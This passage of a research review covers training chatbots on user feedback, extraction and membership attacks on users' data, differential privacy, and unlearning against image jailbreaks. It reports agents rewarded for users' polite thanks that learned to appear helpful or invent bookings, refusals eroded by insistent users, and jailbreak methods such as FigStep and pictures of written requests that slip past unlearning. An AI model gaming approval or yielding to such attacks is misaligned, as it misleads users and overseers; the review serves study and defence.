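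The improvement must come from the follow-ups, because fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers alone lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. A company that trains a new model on an older model's transcripts risks the same result.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. After only 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's more than 85 per cent of the time. The judge had instructions to assess style and ignore factual accuracy, so this test would not have revealed a model that became pleasant and wrong. (It is possible to personalise a chatbot without touching its weights: Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, extract a direction from each user's past chats and add it to the model's internal activity.)

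Kleine Buening and colleagues did not run a safety or sycophancy benchmark. They tested one model on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and found no real change. They also warn that the method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". If a user responds to a refusal by insisting on an answer, the model may well assign the refusal a lower probability given that reply, and training would then weaken the refusal.

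### Does this maximise what users want?

Kleine Buening and colleagues give a mathematical argument that their method maximises the user's hidden reward, meaning how much the user values an answer. They describe the assumptions as idealised. Write x for the conversation, y for the answer and o for the user's next message. The argument assumes that:

- the probability that the user sends o after seeing y is proportional to how common that message is in general, multiplied by e^r(x, y, o), where r(x, y, o) is the reward that the user gets from sending it;
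- the model revises the probability of y in light of o exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

Real users don't choose their messages so neatly, and language models only roughly follow Bayes' rule. If both assumptions held, the average log-ratio for a whole answer would be

r(x, y) − ln Z(x, y),

where r(x, y) is the average reward for the answer and Z(x, y) is the average of e^r(x, y, o) over the messages that people generally send.

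The first term is the hidden reward, but the second also depends on the answer, so it can't be ignored when comparing answers. Suppose an excellent answer is worth 5 to the user whatever they type next. Then r and ln Z are both 5, so the signal is zero. A terrible answer worth −5 whatever the user types next also gets a signal of zero. The formula measures how far an answer shifts the user's next message from what people would usually send, not how much the user likes the answer.

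The argument therefore doesn't establish its conclusion, even if its assumptions are true. The benchmark results don't depend on the argument, so this flaw doesn't affect them. Even a valid proof would show only that the method gives users what they want, and some users want flattery.

### Separating corrections from preferences

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) address the packing list problem in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. Their system, SLIFT, uses a frozen copy of the model to split each follow-up into separate points and sort them into three groups. Suppose the user replies, "You listed socks twice, it's for Norway in January, and what time is it in Oslo?" The duplicate is a Fix, because any good answer would avoid it. Norway is a Spec, a detail that suits this request but that a good answer could have left out. The question about the time is Null, because it contains no information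 about packing lists.

SLIFT then trains two adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the frozen model. One learns only from Fixes, by hindsight rescoring, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The other learns from Specs to read the finished answer and either leave it alone or recommend a specific change. When the training data had no examples of answers to leave alone, Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell from 86.4 to 72.2.

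Only 19 per cent of the points that Qwen3-8B extracted from WildFB were Fixes; 43 per cent were Specs and 38 per cent were Null. A judge model classified 50.4 per cent of the real users' feedback as fully usable, compared with 97.0 per cent of that from simulated users in another dataset. The gap was almost as large after Li and colleagues matched the datasets by type of task. Methods that learn well from simulated users may therefore do much worse with real ones.

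After training on 15,000 examples from WildFB, Qwen3-8B improved from 82.6 to 86.4 on IFEval and from 44.5 to 47.7 on AlpacaEval, with almost no change on MMLU-Pro. Ministral 3, a larger model from Mistral, showed a similar pattern.

Li and colleagues also tested the earlier self-distillation method on the same data, and it made both models worse. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell from 44.5 to 41.8 and its IFEval score from 82.6 to 79.8. This conflicts with the gains that Kleine Buening and colleagues reported for the same model. However, WildFB and *WildFeedback* select from WildChat in different ways, and Li and colleagues trained an adapter. They also had a reason to favor their own method, although they averaged five runs and the drops are larger than the variation between runs. Until someone runs both methods on both datasets, it is unclear whether unsorted follow-ups reliably help.

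SLIFT's tests cover helpfulness, instruction-following and knowledge, but not safety, sycophancy or users who can't tell whether an answer is right. The sorting rules don't include a check for whether a request is harmful. If someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house and then complains about a refusal, "answer the question" could count as a Fix, because any complete answer would have to do that. The frozen model might refuse to sort it that way, but Li and colleagues don't report testing this.

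### Learning every night, and getting worse

When a product repeatedly learns from its users, each update affects the conversations used for the next one. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this with two very small Qwen3 models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) in 127 runs lasting up to a simulated year. The model attempted 30 tasks a day for simulated users, and each night the program fine-tuned an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful.

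Most of the runs used WebShop, an imitation online shop where the 0.6-billion-parameter model had to find and buy what a user requested. The model initially scored about 13 out of 100. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed close to that in a year-long run. When the model judged its own work and could see the user's comments, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5.

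Kongsilp then tried a separate judge that read only the user's reaction and never changed during a run. One version scored politeness as approval. When the model failed to buy the shoes a user wanted, the user said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the judge gave this the highest possible score. In three of the five runs with that version, the model more or less stopped buying anything after the first night.

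An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misread 1.0 per cent of polite complaints and abandoned attempts as success, down from 15.8 per cent. Its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the one that had caused the earlier errors, so part of that improvement is unsurprising. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at least 90 per cent of their training examples were actually successful. They had only about two examples a day, compared with 20 for the judge that had access to the outcome, but Kongsilp did not establish whether having so few examples caused the decline.

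Across 97 two-week runs, those with a higher share of failures in their training data tended to finish with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer comparison because all the runs began at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a separate judge learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those finished at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one finished below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

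Kongsilp also tested uninformed users directly, which the other studies did not. In τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk, customers see the conversation but not the database that records whether the agent did what they asked. The improved judge interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted were failures. After 30 days, the larger model's success rate on airline tasks had fallen from 25 to 2 per cent. Interpreting the customers' words more accurately could not have prevented this, because the customers didn't know whether their requests had been carried out.

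Training only on real successes was safer, but it made the larger model worse at telecom tasks, which it was never trained on. About three quarters of the successes involved airlines, and the model's score rose from 28 to 35 per cent on airline tasks but fell from 32 to 10 per cent on telecom tasks. There were only three runs of each kind, with 20 to 40 test tasks per subject.

All of these experiments used simulated users and models far smaller than commercial chatbots. On WebShop, the main thing the model learned or forgot was to complete a purchase, so the collapse might be less dramatic in a product with subtler skills. Kongsilp ran no safety or sycophancy benchmark, but when users thank an agent for work it never did, their thanks can reward the appearance of help, much as happened with the simulated booking assistant that invented reservations. Kongsilp suggests also learning from what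 users do later, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, because those actions can reveal a failure even when the user had politely thanked the agent.

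## Whether users' own words can be recovered from the weights

Training on people's conversations can leave two kinds of trace in a model. One is a general tendency. Meta's chatbot, for example, learned to say needless goodbyes from many people's heart reactions, and that habit reveals nothing about any one of them. The other is a recoverable record of something one person typed, such as a phone number or a passage of code, which the model will repeat when given the right prompt. OpenAI's leak of 53 images doesn't count as recovery from the weights, because its agents posted stored files.

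A model can memorise users' exact words because training rewards exact prediction. If an email address comes up on several passes through the data, each update makes the model more likely to produce that string, even though it is useless for answering anyone else.

### Extraction tests

In an extraction test, researchers prompt a model and check whether its output matches its training data. They often prompt it with the beginning of a training example to see whether it supplies the rest. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) counted a completion as memorised if changing about a tenth of it or less would turn it into the original.

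A model can also match its training text by guessing well, as any competent model does when it closes an open bracket in a line of code. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives another example, a list of American presidents and their terms of office, which a model can continue perfectly without having memorised that particular list. Pappu and colleagues therefore gave the same prompts to a control model that had not been trained on the examples, and excluded anything the control could also complete.

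*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) shows why tests for memorized data need a control, such as the same model before training. The researchers fine-tuned small models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital, then prompted each model with the text before a patient's or doctor's name, plus the name's first letter. When an output could match any name in the records, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 11,754 matches, but it had scored 9,638 before it trained on the records, presumably because many German names are common. When the model had to give the correct name as its single most likely answer, without the first letter as a hint, it succeeded once before training and once afterwards.

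### The training route matters

Pappu and colleagues used 6,554 artificial Python programs to compare several ways of learning from user data. Some programs contained invented file paths with a person's name in them, such as a folder belonging to "MeganCollins". There were 100 of these paths, each in about 15 programs.

| How the programs were used | Model | Ordinary code memorised | Invented file paths reproduced |
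|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1, 1.8 billion parameters | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training a reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning | Gemma, 2 billion | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference learning | Gemma, 7 billion | 19.5% | 0.6% |

A reward model passes on very little of its training text because the main model learns from the reward model's scores, not from that text. The main model also memorised fewer than 0.5 per cent of the prompts used in reinforcement learning, even after 70 passes through them. Direct preference learning, tested with a relative of Direct Preference Optimization, leaked about as much as fine-tuning for ordinary code.

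A company that trains on ratings through a reward model is therefore less likely to expose users' words than one that trains on transcripts, but many companies do both. When Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the programs and then applied reinforcement learning with other data, 43 to 47 per cent of the 319 ordinary examples it had memorised were still recoverable.

### Finding one person's details

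Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, studied a situation closer to that of a chatbot company. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, assigned them to invented people, and added requests such as drafting an email to a doctor. Each person had an average of 2.7 medical or 2.5 legal conversations. They fine-tuned models on these conversations, then simulated an attack by starting with a prompt such as "The date of birth of Todd Vasquez is" and ranking the possible answers by probability.

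The table shows how often the correct answer was among the attacker's top 50 guesses for the medical data, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and what the attacker knows | Home city | Email address | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, name only | 11.1% → 15.7% | 7.9% → 15.9% | 0% → 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the training reply with personal details removed | 8.0% → 22.6% | 9.0% → 20.8% | 0% → 2.6% |
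| Gemini 2.5 Flash, name only | 2.9% → 8.1% | 5.5% → 13.2% | Not tested |

Fine-tuning clearly leaked some information, although about half of the email addresses found from a name alone could be guessed before fine-tuning. Allowing fifty guesses is also generous, and with five, the success rate for email addresses rose only from 2.5 to 4.6 per cent. The attacker also needs the model's token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

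Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had five guesses and a summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning lowered the success rate for email addresses by 0.6 percentage points at 3 billion parameters, but raised it by 4.8 points at 7 billion and 13.8 points at 14 billion. Repeating a detail had no consistent effect, but no detail appeared ten or more times. Szep and colleagues similarly found that how often a name appeared explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often they could extract it.

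Furukawa and Oprea made sure the personal details appeared in the chatbot's replies, because fine-tuning usually teaches a model to produce only the replies. Whether a model also memorises what the user typed is less certain. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, argue that it doesn't, because it uses the user's words only as context. They attacked booking assistants, which learn to write a structured summary of each request, and recovered the summaries instead. Up to 67 per cent of the individual values they judged most likely to be real, such as a name or a time, were in the training data. For complete bookings, the best figure was 26 per cent, rising to more than 70 per cent if the attacker already knew part of the booking.

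Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models on hospital records in which patients' names appeared only in the input. The models then assigned those names higher probabilities, which suggests that keeping details in the input doesn't fully protect them. However, fine-tuning didn't consistently increase the number of names the researchers could extract from models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and some of the rise in probability may have come from the models learning what hospital paperwork looks like. The risk is probably greatest when a chatbot repeats the user's details in its reply, as it must when it drafts a letter or edits a CV.

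Removing personal details before training helps but is unreliable. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used tool for this, missed nearly half of the locations in Furukawa and Oprea's data and mistook some medication quantities for dates of birth. The model trained on the cleaned data also learned to write placeholders. In medical tasks that required personal details, only 64 per cent of its replies contained no placeholders, compared with 100 per cent for the ordinary model.

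Extraction also works on commercial chatbots, but the published examples involve books and journalism rather than customers' chats. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a few cases. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes extracting pieces of New York Times articles from ChatGPT by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's public service. Famous books appear in many copies across the web, so these results are weak evidence of whether a conversation that entered the data once could be recovered.

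### Membership tests

A membership test asks only whether a text, or a person, was in the training data. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, showed that an attacker doesn't need the exact training text to identify a person. A few other samples of the person's writing can be enough. For each sample, the attacker calculates

ln(probability under the fine-tuned model ÷ probability under a reference model)

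and averages the results. The reference is a similar model that hasn't trained on that person's data. If three emails are 4 times, 2 times and exactly as probable under the fine-tuned model, the score is (1.39 + 0.69 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.69. A high score suggests that the model has learned this person's style or habitual subjects.

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on three datasets. On emails from the energy company Enron, a randomly chosen participant scored higher than a randomly chosen outsider 88 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The figure was 66 per cent for news sites and 56 per cent for Reddit users. The Enron set had only 136 senders, so each supplied a large share of the data, and email signatures make people easier to recognise. Limiting each contributor's data reduced the figure for artificial news sites that repeated a distinctive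 phrase, from 77 per cent with 100 articles each to almost chance with five.

An average like this can hide a high rate of false accusations. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) recommend measuring how many real members a test catches when it wrongly flags almost nobody. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the Enron attack caught only 4.4 per cent of participants. If someone ran it on 10,000 people, 100 of whom had contributed data, it would correctly identify about four contributors and wrongly flag 99 other people.

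Even that calculation assumes that the false-positive rate is known. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) found that the rate could be thousands of times higher among records that weren't in the training data but resembled flagged records that were. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that an outsider can't measure the rate for a commercial model, because that would require a version trained without the disputed data. They consider extraction better evidence, along with watermarks and "canaries", special strings planted in the data beforehand. For example, a user could pick one of 1,000 codes at random and put it in their chats. A model that wasn't trained on those chats would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning that code a higher probability than the other 999.

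Membership tests work better on fine-tuned models, which may be trained on a small dataset several times, than on pretrained ones. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper ran one of the strongest known attacks on pretrained models with up to 1 billion parameters. The attack scored below 70 per cent in practical settings, measured on the same scale as the Enron result.

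Similar attacks exist for other modalities. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier tests on speech and face recognition systems, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues mention extraction from diffusion models, which generate images. These systems differ from a chatbot trained on customers' photographs or voice messages, so the attacks don't show how often such a chatbot would reproduce a face or voice.

### Differential privacy

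Differential privacy is the main protection with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much one person's data can change the result of training. In the usual method, the training program calculates the update that each person's data would cause and shrinks, or "clips", any update longer than a fixed limit. If the limit is 1 and someone's update has length 5, the program divides it by 5. It then sums the updates and adds enough random noise to obscure any single contribution.

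Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let S be any set of possible trained models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such choice,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise. δ allows a small chance that the guarantee fails, and engineers usually set it well below one divided by the number of people.

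When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7. Suppose a model trained without Ana's messages has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing her address. Training on her messages could raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in 1,000, plus δ. When ε is 8, the multiplier is almost 3,000, which puts the limit above 100%, so the guarantee rules nothing out here. The actual risk may still be much lower, because the formula describes the worst case. The guarantee also weakens if a company trains on the same data repeatedly, because the privacy losses accumulate.

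It also matters whether the guarantee covers a person or a single message. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Privacy Unit!* that most evaluations of language models use guarantees that protect one record at a time, so people who contribute more get less protection. The median Enron sender in Kandpal and colleagues' data had 279 emails. By the simplest calculation, an ε of 2 for each email becomes 558 for that sender, which is no real guarantee.

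Protecting individual emails still reduced the success of Kandpal and colleagues' attack from 88 per cent to 65 per cent at an ε of 2, and to 68 per cent at an ε of 32. Some of this drop may have occurred because the model had learned less. Even at an ε of 32, it predicted new emails worse than a model trained without the protection did after a third of one pass through the data. Oddly, at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the attack identified more participants with the protection (10.3 per cent) than without it (4.4 per cent). These percentages are consistent with a test group of 68 people, though, so the difference would be only four people.

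### Google's keyboard

Google uses differential privacy in Gboard, its phone keyboard, which learns to suggest the next word from what people type. Each phone trains on its own text and sends Google an update, while the text stays on the phone. Google then combines the updates from many phones. This method is called federated learning. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) dates the first trials of federated learning to 2017 and the formal privacy guarantees to 2022.

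*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google had deployed more than twenty language models with differential privacy guarantees by 2023. These included all of Gboard's neural networks for predicting the next word, and Google said it would require these guarantees for every future neural language model in the keyboard. For two of the models, Google also used secure aggregation, which adds up the phones' updates without revealing any individual update to the server.

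The published guarantees use a different measure, ρ, which ranged from 0.2 to 2. A standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With δ at one in 10 billion, ε is about 4.5 for the strongest guarantee and 15.6 for the weakest. The corresponding multipliers are roughly 90 and nearly 6 million. The weakest guarantee therefore provides very little formal protection, although clipping and noise still make it harder for a model to memorise one person's typing.

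Google has since combined this approach with synthetic training data. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes using privacy-preserving synthetic text to improve both small and large models. Keyboard models are much smaller than chatbots, and the noise does less harm when a model only needs to learn common phrases from a very large number of people. It would probably do more harm to a chatbot meant to learn from rare, detailed conversations.

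### What deletion can still do

Deleting a chat or opting out keeps the data out of future training runs but doesn't alter a model that has already been trained on it. If the company starts training its next model from the old weights, the new model may retain whatever the old one memorised.

The most thorough remedy is to return to a version of the model that was not trained on the data and retrain it without that data. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, tried this with GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each in only one place, and fine-tuned the model on it. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts, removed every address it produced from the text, and retrained from the original version. The model no longer produced those addresses, but it now produced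 others in response to the same prompts. It took four rounds before the prompts yielded no more addresses.

Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed more new addresses than retraining on unchanged data did. The first model had already assigned the newly exposed addresses unusually high probability, so they were probably close to being extractable before the removal. Deleting one person's data can therefore slightly increase the risk to someone else.

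Adding people's data to the training set can also make other people's data easier to extract. When Borkar and colleagues trained on half of the addresses in their dataset, they extracted 57. When they trained on all of them, they extracted 283, and some addresses from the original half had become easier to extract.

Retraining a large model for every request would be very expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as unlearning, that train the existing model to stop producing particular text. Szep and colleagues found that unlearning and a similar use of preference training balanced privacy and performance more consistently than differential privacy did. But both methods depend on good examples of what to suppress, and neither guarantees that the information is gone. An output filter is easier still, but it blocks the text without changing the weights.

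A failed extraction also doesn't prove that a model has forgotten something. Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases in which an address they couldn't extract at one point became extractable after further training on other text. When they removed text that overlapped with those addresses, such as other people's addresses with the same first name, and repeated the training, only 10 of the 177 became extractable. A company that checks a model for a deleted user's details would need to check again after the next update.

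## Training on text and testing on images, audio and video

Developers can use unlearning to suppress harmful answers as well as personal data. Two studies tested whether safety training on text also works against image attacks, and they reached opposite conclusions.

*Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) reported that unlearning on text alone cut the success rate of both written attacks and attacks with images to below 8 per cent, and found no benefit in adding images to the training. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning on images, on text and on a mixture. Fine-tuning on images worked best, and the researchers concluded that safety learned from text "stays inactive" when an attack arrives as an image.

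### Unlearning with text alone

An earlier version of the first study, *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024), describes the experiment in detail. The researchers used two open models with 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. They trained an adapter on the language model and left the image encoder and the connecting layer alone. Their data consisted of harmful written questions with harmful answers, plus some ordinary questions. The loss had three parts:

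total = −0.5 × (loss on the harmful answer) + (loss on a refusal) + (drift on ordinary questions)

Lowering this total makes the harmful answer less likely and a refusal more likely. If training cuts the probability of one harmful token from 0.50 to 0.05, the loss on that token rises from 0.69 to 3.00 and the total falls by 1.15. Training could keep lowering the total this way until the model was useless, so the third part penalises any change in how the model responds to ordinary questions.

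For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on attacks that combine images and text. FigStep is a small set of pictures, each showing a written harmful instruction, often above an empty numbered list for the model to fill in. JailBreakV is much broader and draws on eight sources. The table shows attack success, measured by Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, on two image tests: Jailbreak in Pieces, which pairs altered images with text meant to look harmless, and a held-out part of JailBreakV.

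| Training | LLaVA-1.5, Pieces | LLaVA-1.5, JailBreakV | LLaVA-1.6, Pieces | LLaVA-1.6, JailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | 54.9% | 40.7% |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 28.5% | 21.0% | 26.8% | 20.0% |
| Refusal training, FigStep images | 61.1% | 38.2% | 53.3% | 39.2% |
| Refusal training, JailBreakV images | 7.9% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 5.3% |

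Text unlearning has the lowest figure in every column, but refusal training on the broad image set comes within 5 points of it. When the researchers instead counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, refusal training did better on the JailBreakV test, with an attack success rate of 0 per cent against about 5 per cent for text unlearning.

The preprint doesn't include unlearning on the broad image set, so its conclusion that images add nothing rests largely on comparing varied text with a narrow set of images. Chakraborty and colleagues themselves attribute image unlearning's poor result to that narrowness. But text training was much faster, taking a little over 2 hours instead of about 14.

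The drop in attack success itself looks well supported. Three volunteers rated a sample of replies without knowing which model had written them. By their ratings, text unlearning reduced attack success on LLaVA-1.5 from 92 to 8 per cent for Jailbreak in Pieces and from 54 to 6 per cent for FigStep.

### Training on threatening pictures

Yang and colleagues tried to make models safer without showing them any refusals. They hoped that a model that saw many threatening scenes would become more cautious. They used GPT-4o-mini to turn summaries of AI safety papers into prompts for 700 ominous pictures, with things like surveillance monitors and warning signs. GPT-4o-mini also wrote neutral answers to questions such as "What does this image show?", which gave 4,200 training examples.

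They tested four models, including the same two versions of LLaVA, on three sets of image attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 39 to 14 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 69 to 24 per cent for LLaVA-1.5. The trained models refused fewer than 4 per cent of harmless requests on a general test.

The researchers then repeated the training with text-only safety data and with a mixture of text and pictures. Training on pictures alone gave the lowest attack success on all four models, 4 to 7 points below the mixture. They attribute this to text training changing only the language model, not the visual pathway. But their picture training also changed only the language model, with the image encoder frozen throughout, so any difference must come from what each kind of training taught the language model.

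### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and FigStep attacks, so neither architecture nor attack type can fully explain their different results. On LLaVA-1.5, the success rate of FigStep attacks fell from 54 to 6 per cent after Chakraborty and colleagues' text unlearning, and was 14 per cent after Yang and colleagues' picture training. People judged the first set of replies and GPT-4o judged the second, so the difference between 6 and 14 per cent means little. But the fall from 54 to 6 per cent is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety learned from text stays inactive.

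The most likely difference is the text training itself. Yang and colleagues describe their text only as safety data, so it may have been less effective. The method may also matter. Chakraborty and colleagues suspect that refusal training makes a model memorise particular prompts, while unlearning steers it away from harmful answers in general. In one of their examples, a model with refusal training starts giving instructions for making drug equipment and continues, while the unlearned model starts a similar sentence but breaks off to refuse. Their explanation is plausible, but their image results don't include a model trained on written refusals without unlearning, which would have tested it.

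A text-trained model can also recognise some image attacks more easily than others. In another example from the preprint, the user shows a picture of drug equipment and asks how to get it onto a plane without anyone noticing. A model could refuse that from the text alone. Text training would probably help less with a photograph of a pipe bomb and the question "How do I make this?"

Both studies also leave other explanations open. Yang and colleagues' models described images thousands of times during training, so they may respond to a FigStep picture by describing the instruction instead of following it. The researchers did find an internal feature linked to caution, and suppressing it made the trained model less safe, which counts against this explanation. Training a model on ordinary pictures, such as kitchens and parks, would be a more direct test, but they didn't do this.

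Chakraborty and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures hardly changed after the fix (68.2 to 68.5 per cent). But the average rating a reward model gave LLaVA-1.5's written answers to ordinary questions fell from 0.49 to 0.31, so the fix may have made the model less useful. They didn't measure how often it refused harmless requests that look risky.

### The same fix against new attacks

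In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) repeated the text unlearning with the same loss on three older models that connect images to language in different ways. LLaVA-1.5 passes image tokens through a small network and places them beside the text. InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 tokens. IDEFICS feeds image information into layers throughout the language model. Attack success on FigStep fell below 5 per cent for all three, which supports Chakraborty and colleagues.

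The same models did much worse on 90 new pictures of written requests, in 11 styles that included role-play and other languages. They failed to refuse 58 to 69 per cent of these requests, and Llama Guard judged 16 to 39 per cent of their replies harmful. Balaji and colleagues say that the pictures recovered most of the behaviour that unlearning had suppressed. However, they report no scores for the original models on these pictures, so it is unclear how much protection remained. Unlearning was still helping if the original models would have answered nearly all of the requests. Either way, a model that resists FigStep may not resist other pictures of text.

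Human annotators checked both automatic measures on a wider sample of replies. Only 69 per cent of the replies without a refusal phrase were harmful, and many of the others were nonsense. Llama Guard undercounted harmful replies, missing 49 per cent of them overall and 74 per cent of those from models that had been through unlearning. The true rate of harmful replies for the 90 pictures probably lies between the two measures.

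The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, unlearning on image attacks and testing on 72 written requests. LLaVA-1.5 failed to refuse 40 per cent of these, IDEFICS 32 per cent and InstructBLIP 3 per cent. The requests included a question about materials for controlled demolition in mining, which a good model might answer. Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning carries over better from text to images than from images to text. But the two directions used different training data, and the text-trained models didn't face the same 72 requests, so the apparent asymmetry may come from the tests.

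To improve the transfer, Balaji and colleagues used a small sample from the other modality to find the parts of the language model that matter most to both modalities, and applied unlearning only to those parts. Llama Guard then flagged none of the replies to the 90 pictures as harmful. This is weak evidence, because Llama Guard misses most harmful replies from unlearned models. The researchers also highlight whichever setting worked best for each model on those same pictures. With the settings chosen for their other experiments, only IDEFICS clearly improved, with the share of requests it failed to refuse falling from 64 to 22 per cent. The share changed from 69 to 63 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 58 to 64 per cent for InstructBLIP.

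### Forgetting the same fact by name and by picture

A fairer comparison would use the same content in both modalities. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, using facts about 250 people, places and other things that models recognise from both a name and a photograph. For example, one question asks where Taylor Swift was born, and the matching question shows her photograph and asks where the person in the image was born.

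The researchers trained some copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on text alone and others on text with pictures, then tested every copy in both formats, using new photographs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from copies trained to reply that they didn't know. "Other facts" are ones the model should have kept.

| Training | Target facts, by name | Other facts, by name | Target facts, by picture | Other facts, by picture |
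|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 80.8 |
| Text only | 52.9 | 70.1 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| Text with pictures | 64.3 | 72.4 | 48.8 | 69.9 |

Training the model on text to forget target facts cut its accuracy on them by 32 points when the question gave the name, but by only 10 when it used a picture. Accuracy on the other picture questions fell by 9 points, so nearly all of that 10-point drop reflects a general decline in answering questions about pictures. Training with pictures carried over better, cutting accuracy on the target facts by 21 points in text-only questions, compared with 10 for the other facts.

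Liu and colleagues found that forgetting carried over better from pictures to text than from text to pictures with all four training methods they tried, and again with a 32-billion-parameter model. Balaji and colleagues reported the opposite. Part of the reason may be that the picture training also included text. A typical example paired a photograph with a written passage about the person's birthplace, leaving out only the name, so the model was also learning about the written fact.

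The experiment is better evidence about requests to delete personal information than about refusals of harmful requests. A model that no longer answers questions about someone by name may still answer when a user uploads their photograph, because in text training it can learn to react to words like "Taylor Swift", which a photograph doesn't contain. A refusal to help with weapons has to work for many different wordings, so it may depend less on any one of them and carry over to images better.

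### A classifier with one modality left out

*OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer to images, audio and video, but with a safety classifier instead of a chatbot. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, a small omni-model, on more than 210,000 examples of safe and unsafe material. For each input, the classifier outputs a verdict, a list of any rules broken and an explanation.

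The researchers then trained four more versions, each without text, images, video or audio, and tested how well each version handled the modality it had missed. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are really harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Meta built Llama Guard 3 Vision to check conversations about images. When Zhu and colleagues gave it images alone, it classified them all as safe. This gave it an F1 of 0, but its average accuracy was still 64 per cent, because a classifier that calls everything safe is right about all the safe images.

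In the table below, the first column of scores shows Qwen2.5-Omni's average before this training, calculated from the paper's main results. The last column shows the average for the three versions trained on the modality being tested.

| Modality tested | Before training | Modality left out | Modality included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6 | 84.7 | 88.1 |
| Images | 56.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| Video | 66.5 | 76.6 | 78.9 |
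| Audio | 54.8 | 65.1 | 64.6 |

Leaving a modality out of training reduced performance by at most 3.4 points, and every version still did at least 10 points better than the original model on the modality it had missed. The paper's overall averages of 81.8 and 79.4 leave out audio, and including it lowers them to 77.5 and 75.8. The F1 and accuracy figures for text may also be swapped, since the full classifier's main results are an F1 of 77.2 and an accuracy of 88.0. Neither problem changes the conclusion that performance fell only slightly.

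Oddly, the classifier did slightly better on audio without audio training than with it. Zhu and colleagues trace this to one of the audio tests, made up of written prompts read aloud by a speech synthesiser. The version trained without text did badly on this test, which lowered the average for the three versions trained on audio. The version trained without audio had still seen text, and written examples seem to have been about as useful as spoken ones for this kind of material. The test provides little evidence about harm conveyed by tone of voice or background noise.

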